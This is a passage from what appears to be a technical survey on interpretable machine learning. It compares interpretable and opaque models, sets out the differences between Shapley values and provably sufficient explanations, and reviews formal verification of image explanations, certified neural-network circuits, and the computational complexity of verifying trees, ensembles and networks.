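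*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) directly compares an additive model, called an explainable boosting machine, with other models. In the main comparison, the additive model and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 wouldn't matter, so by their standard the additive model was no worse than any of its competitors. It made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

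This is strong evidence for one kind of screening, in which each risk factor may contribute more or less separately. Additive models do worse when features interact. Suppose either of two drugs alone raises a patient's risk by 10 percentage points, but taking both leaves it unchanged. A model with one term for each drug would add 20 points for a patient who takes both. A term for the pair solves this, but an effect that depends on five features at once would need a term that nobody could plot.

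The choice of interpretable method also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. Methods that aimed for the smallest possible models took much longer to train. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. A company that finds one decision tree inaccurate has therefore not shown that the task needs an opaque model.

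"Usually" also leaves open how much is lost in the exceptions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That would be enough for choosing advertisements, but the difference could matter in a hospital, where a patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

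The distinction between interpretable and black-box models is also becoming less clear. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model for a new table in a single pass. People can read these curves even though they can't read the network that produced them.

### Images and language

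The third premise fails for most work with images and language. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, for the same reason that nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, and proposes a different kind of interpretability for images. She describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. These comparisons determine the answer, so they explain it faithfully, and the network is about as accurate as the ordinary networks its designers started from.

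But only the last step is readable. A deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and the result may depend on the background or the lighting. The model isn't interpretable by Lipton's strict definition, which requires a person to be able to follow every calculation. "Partly interpretable" is a better description, and in that weaker sense the premise may hold for some image tasks.

Researchers are trying something similar for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats an explanation of a model as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone changes the inputs or internal states it refers to, and if training prepared the model for such changes. The second condition rules out the strange inputs that let Slack and colleagues fool LIME and SHAP. But a model must be specially trained to meet both conditions, and such a model is still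 far from something a person could read from beginning to end.

These exceptions include some serious decisions. Radiologists work with images, and much of a patient's record is free text. A hospital that refused opaque models for either would have to do without automated help or accept much worse predictions.

### Whether reading a model helps people

The best-known case in which reading a model may have saved lives is the pneumonia project of the 1990s, where readable rules exposed the misleading asthma pattern. The project's neural network was more accurate than the simpler alternatives, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. They chose a less accurate model that they could check. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' additive model was readable without a similar loss of accuracy.

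The researchers who found the pattern knew about medicine and had time to study the model before anyone used it. A doctor or judge who sees a single prediction is in a different position. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied people in a similar position, in experiments with 3,800 participants. The models they gave participants behaved identically, but differed in the number of features and in whether participants could see how the model worked.

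People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

This finding is awkward for Rudin's argument because the participants saw the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the cause. It fits her remark that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. But the participants were ordinary people estimating apartment prices, and a trained doctor who uses the same model every day might learn to read it better. Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the results of user studies on explanations as mixed, and notes that researchers mostly evaluate explanations with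 computed scores instead.

The pneumonia project and the experiments are compatible if interpretability mainly helps people who inspect a model in advance. In that case, a hospital should have a group of experts inspect the full model before anyone uses it. It shouldn't assume that showing the model's workings beside each prediction will make doctors more careful.

### Reliability before explanation

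Some philosophers and lawyers draw a different conclusion, at least for medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked, and prescribed it for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. But plausible medical theories have often been wrong, and some treatments based on them did harm. London concludes that patients are better off with a model that has proved accurate in careful tests than with a less accurate one that doctors can understand.

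In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations don't provide real understanding of an opaque model. But they would still allow opaque models. They want regulators to stop asking for explanations and focus on whether a product is safe and effective, using clinical trials where appropriate.

If a model finds more tumours and raises fewer false alarms than radiologists in a well-designed trial, patients benefit whether or not anyone can explain how the model works. An interpretable model that hasn't been tested in such a trial doesn't offer comparable assurance.

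Testing against past records would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the rule described those records accurately. A trial in which the model decided whom to send home could have exposed it, but patients might have died first, whereas reading the rules put nobody at risk. A model can also pass a trial in one hospital and fail in another, as might happen to the X-ray network if the second hospital labelled its images differently.

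Outside medicine, good trials are often impossible. A court that keeps a defendant in jail can't observe whether he would have reoffended, and a lender rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Records in these fields can be misleading in the same way as the pneumonia records, and there may be no safe experiment to correct them. The law often requires reasons for such decisions, and people who want to contest one need those reasons because they can't find a mistake in their own file from a model's average accuracy.

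Rudin adds that judges have to combine a score with other information. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects many judges don't know this. If they assume the score already includes it, they will give the crime's seriousness too little weight. A published list of inputs would correct that mistake even if the model remained opaque, but judges still wouldn't know how much each input mattered.

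### Two rules that Rudin proposes

The stricter of Rudin's two suggested policies would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same performance existed. On her evidence, this would rule out COMPAS in Florida, but it would not affect most image classifiers. A regulator would have to define "the same performance", as the cardiovascular researchers did with their margin of 0.005, and decide who must look for the interpretable model. Companies would have little reason to look hard, since a short rule list is difficult to sell.

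Her milder policy would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Each report would test whether interpretable models do as well for one decision, so the policy doesn't depend on the claim that they usually do. A hospital could then see that an opaque model for heart screening gains 0.001 in accuracy, or that one for reading X-rays gains a great deal, and judge whether the gain justifies using a model its own experts can't read. The report would have to use data from the place where the model will operate, and any faults in those data would still affect its results.

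## Using verification to check explanations

Hospitals and lenders that keep an opaque model still have to explain its decisions, and popular tools such as LIME and SHAP don't guarantee that an explanation is true of the model. A verifier can provide that guarantee if the explanation makes a definite claim about how the model behaves on a stated set of inputs.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the model's decision whatever the other features are. For a model f, an input v and a set of features S, the claim is:

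for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

This is an ordinary specification. The precondition fixes the features in S at their values in v and lets the rest vary, and the postcondition requires the same decision. A verifier can either prove that S is sufficient or find a counterexample, an input that matches v on every feature in S but gets a different decision.

The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient reason, which stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Some call it an abductive explanation or a prime implicant.

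Suppose a lender asks three yes/no questions, a, b and c, counts each yes as 1, and approves a loan if 2a + b + c ≥ 2. An applicant answers yes to a and b and no to c, which gives her a score of 3. To find her reason, we free one answer at a time:

1. Free c. With a = 1 and b = 1, the score is at least 3, so the lender always approves, and c can stay free.
2. Free b as well. With a = 1, the score is at least 2, so b can stay free too.
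3. Free a as well. An applicant who answers no to everything scores 0 and gets a refusal. This is a counterexample, so a has to stay fixed.

The result is a = 1. Starting with a gives the same result, because an applicant with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 scores only 1. So a = 1 is her only minimal sufficient reason.

We could list all eight possible applicants in this example. A model with 50 yes/no features has more than 10¹⁵ possible inputs, but the procedure needs only 50 calls to a verifier.

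Other applicants can have several minimal reasons. For someone who answers yes to all three questions, a = 1 is one minimal reason, and b = 1 together with c = 1 is another. The procedure finds a = 1 if it frees b and c first, and finds the other reason if it frees a first. Both reasons are proved and minimal, so a lender could choose the order that produces the more presentable one. The lender could instead promise the smallest reason, but that is much harder to find. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that, for ordinary neural networks, finding it can take a number of verifier calls that grows exponentially with the number of features.

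Reasons for a decision are closely related to ways of reversing it. For the applicant who answered yes to everything, changing a and b would lead to a refusal, and so would changing a and c, but no single change would. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one answer from each of these pairs, since otherwise the decision could be reversed without changing any answer in the reason. The minimal sets that meet this condition are a alone and b with c, which are exactly her two minimal reasons. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) describes this relationship and notes that it can be used to compute the inputs that fool a classifier from its explanations, and the explanations from those inputs.

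### Why Shapley values give a different answer

SHAP gives each feature a score called a Shapley value. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely for each of the lender's questions. Before anyone knows the first applicant's answers, her chance of approval is 5/8. We then learn her answers one by one and credit each change in that chance to the answer just learned. The Shapley value is the average over all six possible orders:

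| Order of learning | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| c, a, b | 1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| c, b, a | 1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Average | 10/24 | 1/24 | −2/24 |

Both b and c get non-zero scores, although neither belongs to any minimal sufficient reason for this applicant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls such features irrelevant and points out that they are never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. The discrepancy can be much larger than in the loan example. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports classifiers for which a feature essential to the prediction gets a score of zero.

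*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* reports that some people defend Shapley values by arguing that the two methods may measure unrelated kinds of importance, in which case a disagreement between them is not a fault in either. The loan example supports this. If we know nothing else about the applicant, learning that b = 1 raises her chance of approval from 5/8 to 3/4. The score for b reflects that average effect, whereas a sufficient reason concerns what her answers guarantee.

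The critics reply that researchers have not presented Shapley values this way. They quote earlier work by Strumbelj and Kononenko, in which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The calculation is correct for the question it answers, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that users may think it answers a different one. An applicant who saw −2/24 beside c would naturally think that her "no" had counted against her, when it could not have affected her result.

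*The Explanation Game* (2025) concludes that people should stop using existing versions of SHAP where explanations must be rigorous, and proposes a new definition of the scores that links them more closely to sets of features. One simple way to link them is to replace the chance of approval with 1 if the known answers settle the decision and 0 if they don't. The first applicant's scores would then be 1 for a and 0 for b and c.

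### Testing the popular tools

A verifier can also check explanations from other sources. Ignatiev gives the example of a small model that sorts animals into seven classes and correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a tool that uses sampling to look for rules that nearly always lead to the same prediction, explains this prediction by the animal's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

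The proved explanation is that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. With these values, the other six classes have scores of about −0.05. The score for "reptile" is 0.029 if the animal is venomous and −0.044 if it isn't. It is the highest score either way, so the explanation leaves out venom, even though venom is the only remaining feature that affects the reptile score.

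Ignatiev also reports a larger test on boosted trees. For each person in five datasets, a solver checked whether the features in an explanation were sufficient. The table shows how often they were not.

| Dataset | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Reoffending | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
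| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

These figures make the tools look worse than they are. The weights that LIME and SHAP produce are not claims that any set of features is sufficient. An explanation also failed if it had a single counterexample anywhere in the input space, so an explanation that was wrong for only a handful of inputs counted the same as one that was wrong half the time.

Another experiment measured how often the explanations failed. Anchor had estimated that about 99% of the inputs matching its rules would get the same prediction. An approximate counting program estimated the share at 67% to 87% across three datasets, and at 80% to 92% among inputs near the original. The models were a simplified kind of neural network, and the program's guarantee allowed for large errors, though Ignatiev notes that the program is usually far more accurate than it guarantees. Even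 so, the explanations apparently failed much more often than Anchor had estimated.

A verifier also has an advantage against rigged classifiers like those of Slack and colleagues, because it covers real inputs as well as artificial ones. If changing only a person's race reverses the decision, every sufficient reason for that decision must include race. However, a regulator would need the model itself to use a verifier, whereas LIME and SHAP only require the ability to run it.

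### Impossible inputs and unhelpful reasons

A verifier considers many inputs that could never occur. The explanation for the pit viper has to mention feathers because the input space includes legless animals with feathers. In a lending model, a proof might have to cover a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. Covering such cases makes explanations longer and can make a good short explanation fail verification.

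Ignatiev notes that the calculation can leave out irrelevant parts of the input space. But somebody first has to write down which combinations are possible, which is the specification problem again. If the list wrongly excludes some real people, the proof won't cover them.

A sufficient reason can also be true without telling someone what they need to know. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who answered yes to b but no to a and c. Her only minimal sufficient reason is a = 0 and c = 0, since with those answers she can score at most 1. That explains the refusal, but she probably wants to know what would have got her the loan. A yes to either a or c would have been enough. This kind of explanation is closer to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

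With a large model, a verifier can prove that no change to certain features would have helped, which a few trial runs can't do. An applicant who was thinking of closing a credit card to improve her score might find such a proof useful.

### Explaining decisions about images

For images, letting the other features take any value is usually too demanding. If someone could repaint most of a picture, hardly any decision would survive. Wu, Wu and Barrett's method VeriX, from 2023, therefore limits how far each feature can move. It looks for a set of pixels S such that:

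for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each pixel i in S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every other pixel, then f(x) and f(v) give the same class.

This is local robustness with some of the pixels held fixed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes how such methods work. The methods take the pixels one at a time and use a verifier to check whether the decision stays the same when that pixel and all those already freed can vary. If the verifier proves that it does, the method frees the pixel. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the pixel stays in the explanation. After a timeout, the explanation is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal.

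The choice of ε largely determines how many pixels the explanation includes. If the network is locally robust at radius ε, the explanation is empty, because no pixel has to stay fixed. At a large enough radius, almost every pixel may have to stay fixed. The explanation therefore shows which pixels must not change if the decision is to stay the same under disturbances of a given size. It does not establish the broader claim that the network recognised the object by those pixels.

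A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit requires 784 calls to the verifier. VeriX+, a later version, tests pixels in groups and halves a group only when the proof fails. FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, also starts with groups but switches to single pixels after the proof fails for one group. It also reuses the case splits from the previous call and starts each search for a counterexample from the last search's near miss. The table shows average results for 100 images on very small networks, with all three methods using the same verifier.

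| Network and images | Radius | Pixels in explanation | One by one, as in VeriX | In groups, as in VeriX+ | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs, digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 ReLUs, traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 ReLUs, digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 ReLUs, traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 ReLUs, small photographs | 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

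FaVeX is up to 16 times faster than the group method, but its explanations are no smaller. Their size depends more on the order in which the method tries the pixels. For the traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, the explanation had 737 pixels with VeriX's original order and 352 with FaVeX's.

De Palma and colleagues also tested a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, which its developers had trained to be verifiable. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the standard method found no counterexamples. It kept every pixel in the explanation only because the verifier had run out of time, so nobody knows whether any of them was necessary. The researchers describe one of these explanations as too large to be meaningful.

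They propose a definition that separates the pixels into two groups. If the verifier can't decide about a pixel, they list it as unknown but let it vary in later calls. This gives the verifier a larger region to search, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Each row of the table averages just three images.

| Images | Method | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time |
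|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| Digits | new definition | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| Small photographs | new definition | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

Explanations under the new definition are faster to compute and give more information, but the explanation for a digit still covers 58% of the picture. For one digit, De Palma and colleagues find that the pixels with counterexamples suggest how it could turn into another digit. They measured how quickly the explanations were computed and how large they were, but did not test whether the highlighted pixels help other people understand the network.

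The division into groups also depends on the verifier. In an example with nine medical measurements, one measurement could vary safely under the standard definition but counted as decisive under the new one, because an earlier measurement that the verifier hadn't been able to settle was now varying too. A faster computer might have settled that measurement and produced a different explanation of the same decision.

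### Explanations aimed at one mistake

VeriX has to rule out a change to any other class, so its explanation depends heavily on the nearest class. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes effort on harmless errors. In their example, a network that recognises a stop sign is closest to confusing it with a "no passing" sign, but confusing it with a 60 km/h speed limit sign would be far more dangerous.

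Wang and colleagues' method, ViTaX, lets the user choose the dangerous class. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between that class and the right one, then finds the largest number of top-ranked pixels that can vary by ε without the dangerous class overtaking the right one. In an example with 16 features, the top 16 fail, the top 8 fail and the top 4 pass. The method then searches between 4 and 8 and finds that 5 is the largest number that passes. Because the range halves each time, the number of verification calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Wang and colleagues report that, by their own measure, their explanations are more than 30% more faithful than those of existing methods.

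ViTaX varies its chosen pixels and holds the others fixed, which is the reverse of a sufficient reason. Its proof therefore doesn't cover a disturbance that also affects the rest of the sign, as rain or a shadow would. The basic version also compares only two classes, so the model could still choose a third. For an engineer worried that the model will confuse two particular classes, this guarantee may still be more useful than a broad explanation that covers half the image.

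### Readable models also need checking

Bassan and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient reason is much easier to find for a neural additive model, in which a small neural network calculates each feature's contribution.

Suppose an applicant is 5 points above the pass mark, and changes within the allowed range could lower the contributions of three features by up to 4, 2 and 2 points. If we free the first feature, we can't free either of the others, because 4 + 2 is more than 5, so the explanation contains two features. If we free the other two instead, the total fall is at most 4, and the explanation contains only the first feature. Freeing features in increasing order of their largest possible fall always gives the smallest explanation.

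A verifier calculates these falls separately for each small network, only precisely enough to rank the features. A binary search then finds how many features can be free at once. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments, this was faster than older methods and gave smaller explanations, even though those methods guaranteed only that no feature was superfluous.

They also give a reason to check models that people can already read. An additive model can be read one feature at a time, but its decision depends on the sum, and people can easily misjudge the combined effect of several small changes. In a credit model, a user looking at the curves might conclude that one feature was enough to secure a positive result, when small changes to two others could reverse it. A curve plotted from sampled points can also miss a narrow dip.

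### Certifying circuits

Verification can also check claims about a network's interior, such as which circuit produces a behaviour. To test these claims, researchers in mechanistic interpretability switch off the parts outside the circuit, for example by setting them to zero, and check whether the output stays about the same. They usually do this for a limited set of inputs, so the circuit might fail on inputs they didn't test.

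Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace these spot checks with proofs. They place the full network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. A verifier then checks this specification:

for every x within ε of one of the example images, |full(x) − circuit(x)| ≤ δ,

where full(x) and circuit(x) are the two scores for the correct class and δ is the allowed difference. For a network that outputs a single number instead of classes, the two scores are simply the two outputs.

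To find a circuit, the method starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time, working from the last layer back to the first. It removes a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the specification. This is the same procedure that found a = 1 for the loan applicant, applied to parts of a network instead of answers.

Hadad and colleagues compared this method with a version that checked only the example images, three at a time. They then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits held throughout the region around those images. The parts were single neurons in the digit network and small pattern detectors, called filters, in the other networks. The TaxiNet network uses camera images to guide a taxiing aircraft.

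| Data | Parts in network | Sampled circuit: parts | Sampled circuit: held | Sampled circuit: time | Certified circuit: parts | Certified circuit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

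All the certified circuits held, as expected, because the method never removes a part without a proof. Most sampled circuits failed, although they were usually only a few parts smaller than the certified ones. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time while checking a sampled circuit.

The sampled version was a weak baseline because it used only three images per circuit. Testing a few thousand slightly altered copies of each image might have exposed many of the failures, though it would not have given a proof. This would have taken little time compared with the 50 minutes for a certified circuit on CIFAR-10.

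A circuit can also fail here without choosing a different class, because it fails whenever its score for the correct class is off by more than δ at some point in the region. And since the specification ignores the other classes' scores, a certified circuit could still pick the wrong class. Hadad and colleagues therefore tried another requirement on the digits, that the winning class keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. 73% of the sampled circuits met this requirement, with an average of 5.2 neurons. The certified circuits needed an average of 12.0, so the number of extra neurons needed for a guarantee depends heavily on what it has to cover.

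### Realistic values for the missing parts

Setting the parts outside a circuit to zero may put the network in a state that no real image would produce. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee. The circuit runs on a fixed image, while the parts outside it can take any values they would take for some image in a chosen region. The circuit's score must stay within δ of the full network's score for all of these values.

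They encode this as a single verification problem by running the full network on one input and the circuit on another, and copying the values of the parts outside the circuit from the first run to the second. Of the circuits found by setting parts to zero, 38% to 58% passed this test, depending on the data, compared with 33% to 63% of those found by setting parts to their average values. Circuits certified for this property were about the same size as the others, and slightly smaller for digits.

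On CIFAR-10, however, the certified circuits contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, and each took about an hour and a half to find. The verifier also could not resolve 31% of the checks on uncertified CIFAR-10 circuits, so those percentages are less reliable.

### What makes a circuit minimal

People generally find smaller circuits easier to interpret, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", which they illustrate with a toy network of six parts. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are on. Part 1 copies x₂. Parts 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Parts 4 and 5 are on when the inputs differ, and part 6 is always off. The full network's output always equals x₂, because parts 2 and 3 cancel, and so do parts 4 and 5.

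| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | parts 1 and 6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any part or group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | part 1 |

The circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 shows how a search can get stuck. Removing only part 2 or only part 3 breaks the circuit, so a method that removes one part at a time stops with all three still in place. Removing both would leave part 1, which works alone.

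This can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. Sufficient reasons always have this property, because fixing more features can't make the decision less certain. Circuits don't in general, but Hadad and colleagues prove that they do if they satisfy both guarantees at once and two conditions hold. The region for the outside parts must include the region for the inputs, and any mixture of values that the parts can take separately must also be possible together. Intuitively, if a circuit works whatever values the outside parts take, it also works when some of them take their correct values. Removing parts one at a time then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

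To find the smallest circuit, researchers can look at groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each of these groups, and the smallest set of parts that does so is the smallest circuit. The same logic linked the loan applicant's reasons to the ways of reversing her decision. There are far too many groups to check them all, so the researchers considered groups of up to three parts in the digit network, which gave a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some cases the simpler method had already found a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

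### When the circuit is nearly the whole network

The size of a certified circuit grows with the region it must cover. For digits, it rose from 14.5 of 31 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at 0.05. For TaxiNet, it was 7.9 of 8 filters at a radius of 0.01. A proof that reproducing a network's behaviour requires almost all of the network is valid but explains very little.

These networks are also tiny. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters, while the models that most interest mechanistic interpretability researchers have billions. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to handle larger networks as verifiers improve. But each certified circuit takes many verifier calls, on a problem larger than the original network, so the method will probably lag behind ordinary robustness proofs in the size of network it can handle.

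A certified circuit also identifies which parts are enough without describing what they do. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, Hadad and colleagues found that the certified circuit kept a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit had dropped. The filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the disturbance was, and the researchers suggest that it may help to stabilise the signal there. They based this suggestion on coloured maps of that single image, and the proof doesn't cover it. To verify it, someone would first have to state precisely what the filter computes.

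## Using interpretability to make proofs possible

Researchers certify a circuit by using a verifier to check their understanding of a network. Understanding can also make verification easier, because a proof may need far fewer steps if a model has a simple structure or if someone has worked out how a complicated model reaches its outputs.

For most questions, a single decision tree or a table of points is easier to verify than a neural network, but some interpretable models are just as hard to verify, even though anyone can read them.

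### Four questions about four kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tested common beliefs about interpretability mathematically. It compared how much computation it takes to answer the same questions about linear models, decision trees and ReLU networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

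In both comparisons, every feature is a yes/no answer. A linear model gives points for the answers and compares the total with a pass mark. A decision tree starts with one question, and each answer leads either to another question or to a "leaf", which holds the decision.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Tree ensemble | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
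| Are these answers a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some answers fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other labels mark problems for which most researchers believe no fast algorithm exists. In a coNP-complete problem, the "no" answers are the ones with short evidence, which here is a counterexample. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which require counting solutions, are harder still.

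The first two rows are ordinary verification problems. The smallest change that reverses a decision measures local robustness, where distance is the number of changed answers.

For a linear model, answering the first three questions only requires sorting. The lender approves a loan if 2a + b + c ≥ 2, and the applicant answered yes to a and b but no to c, so she gets two points for a and one for b. Changing the most valuable answers first gives the smallest change that reverses the decision, and keeping the most valuable answers gives the smallest sufficient reason. In her case, both consist of a alone.

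A program can check a decision tree leaf by leaf. To test whether a set of answers is a sufficient reason, it ignores the leaves those answers rule out and checks whether all the others hold the same decision. Counting inputs is also easy, because a leaf reached after three different questions covers exactly one-eighth of all possible inputs.

The ordering does not hold between the two simple models, because linear models are easier than trees in the third row and harder in the fourth. A sufficient reason for a tree's decision must block every path to a leaf with the opposite decision, and one answer may block several paths. Finding the fewest answers that block all of them is a covering problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every tree.

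Counting the applicants that a points table approves is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. But Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can count them quickly if the points are small whole numbers, and can quickly approximate the count for any points. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of neural networks.

They also compared shallow networks with deep ones. The hardness results in the table apply even to networks with only a few layers, so they can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer scale of difficulty, they showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result holds for weights with a limited number of digits and relies on an unproved assumption about the scale.

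All these results concern how much computation is needed in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

### Why combining simple models makes verification hard

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that ensembles are hard to verify by turning a logic puzzle into a set of small trees. The construction works on the puzzle that showed how hard neural networks are:

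(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Each clause becomes a tree with at most three questions on any path. There are three clauses, so each tree returns 1 if its clause is true and −3 if it is false. The ensemble adds up the results. Setting X₀ to true and X₁ and X₂ to false satisfies every clause, so the total is 3. Changing X₂ to true makes the second clause false, and the total falls to 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The total is positive only if the whole formula is true, so a verifier that could always decide whether the ensemble can return a positive number could also decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

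Each of these trees is small enough to read in a few seconds, so making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty. Bassan and colleagues prove the same for the other questions in the table. Having fewer trees does help. If the number of trees is fixed, all the questions except the smallest sufficient reason can be answered in polynomial time, because a program can go through every combination of leaves. But three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, and ten such trees have 10³⁰.

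Combining even two linear models can make verification computationally hard. Suppose a bank approves an applicant only if two points tables both approve her. One requires her total to be at least 1,000,000, and the other uses the same points but requires the total to be at most 1,000,000. The bank then approves only applicants who score exactly 1,000,000. Finding out whether any such applicant could exist is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues base their proof for two linear models on it. The difficulty depends on the points being large or finely graded, however. With 50 questions worth up to 100 whole points each, no total exceeds 5,000, and a computer can quickly list every possible total.

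Rule lists can be hard to verify too. The logic puzzle above also makes a rule list:

1. If X₀, X₁ and X₂ are all false, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if X₀ and X₂ are true and X₁ is false, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if X₁ is true and X₂ and X₃ are false, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

A clerk could apply this list, or one with 5,000 such rules, to any applicant. But deciding whether the longer list would ever approve anyone means solving a logic problem with 5,000 clauses. The short lists that Rudin recommends avoid this difficulty because a program can try every combination of the few features they mention.

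A model can also be too large for a person to understand but still easy to verify. For example, a program can check a decision tree with 100,000 leaves one leaf at a time. And if each tree in an ensemble uses only one feature, the ensemble is an additive model, so a verifier can find the worst value of each feature separately, even with thousands of trees. How hard verification is depends less on how simple each part looks than on how many features interact.

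### Verifying boosted trees in practice

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) presents a way to verify the local robustness of boosted trees without checking most of the combinations of leaves from different trees.

The analysis starts with a single decision tree. If the features are numbers, each question compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether income is above $30,000, so each leaf covers a box of inputs. The largest safe radius around an example is the distance to the nearest box with a different decision. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, finding this radius exactly takes at most 1,000 distance calculations.

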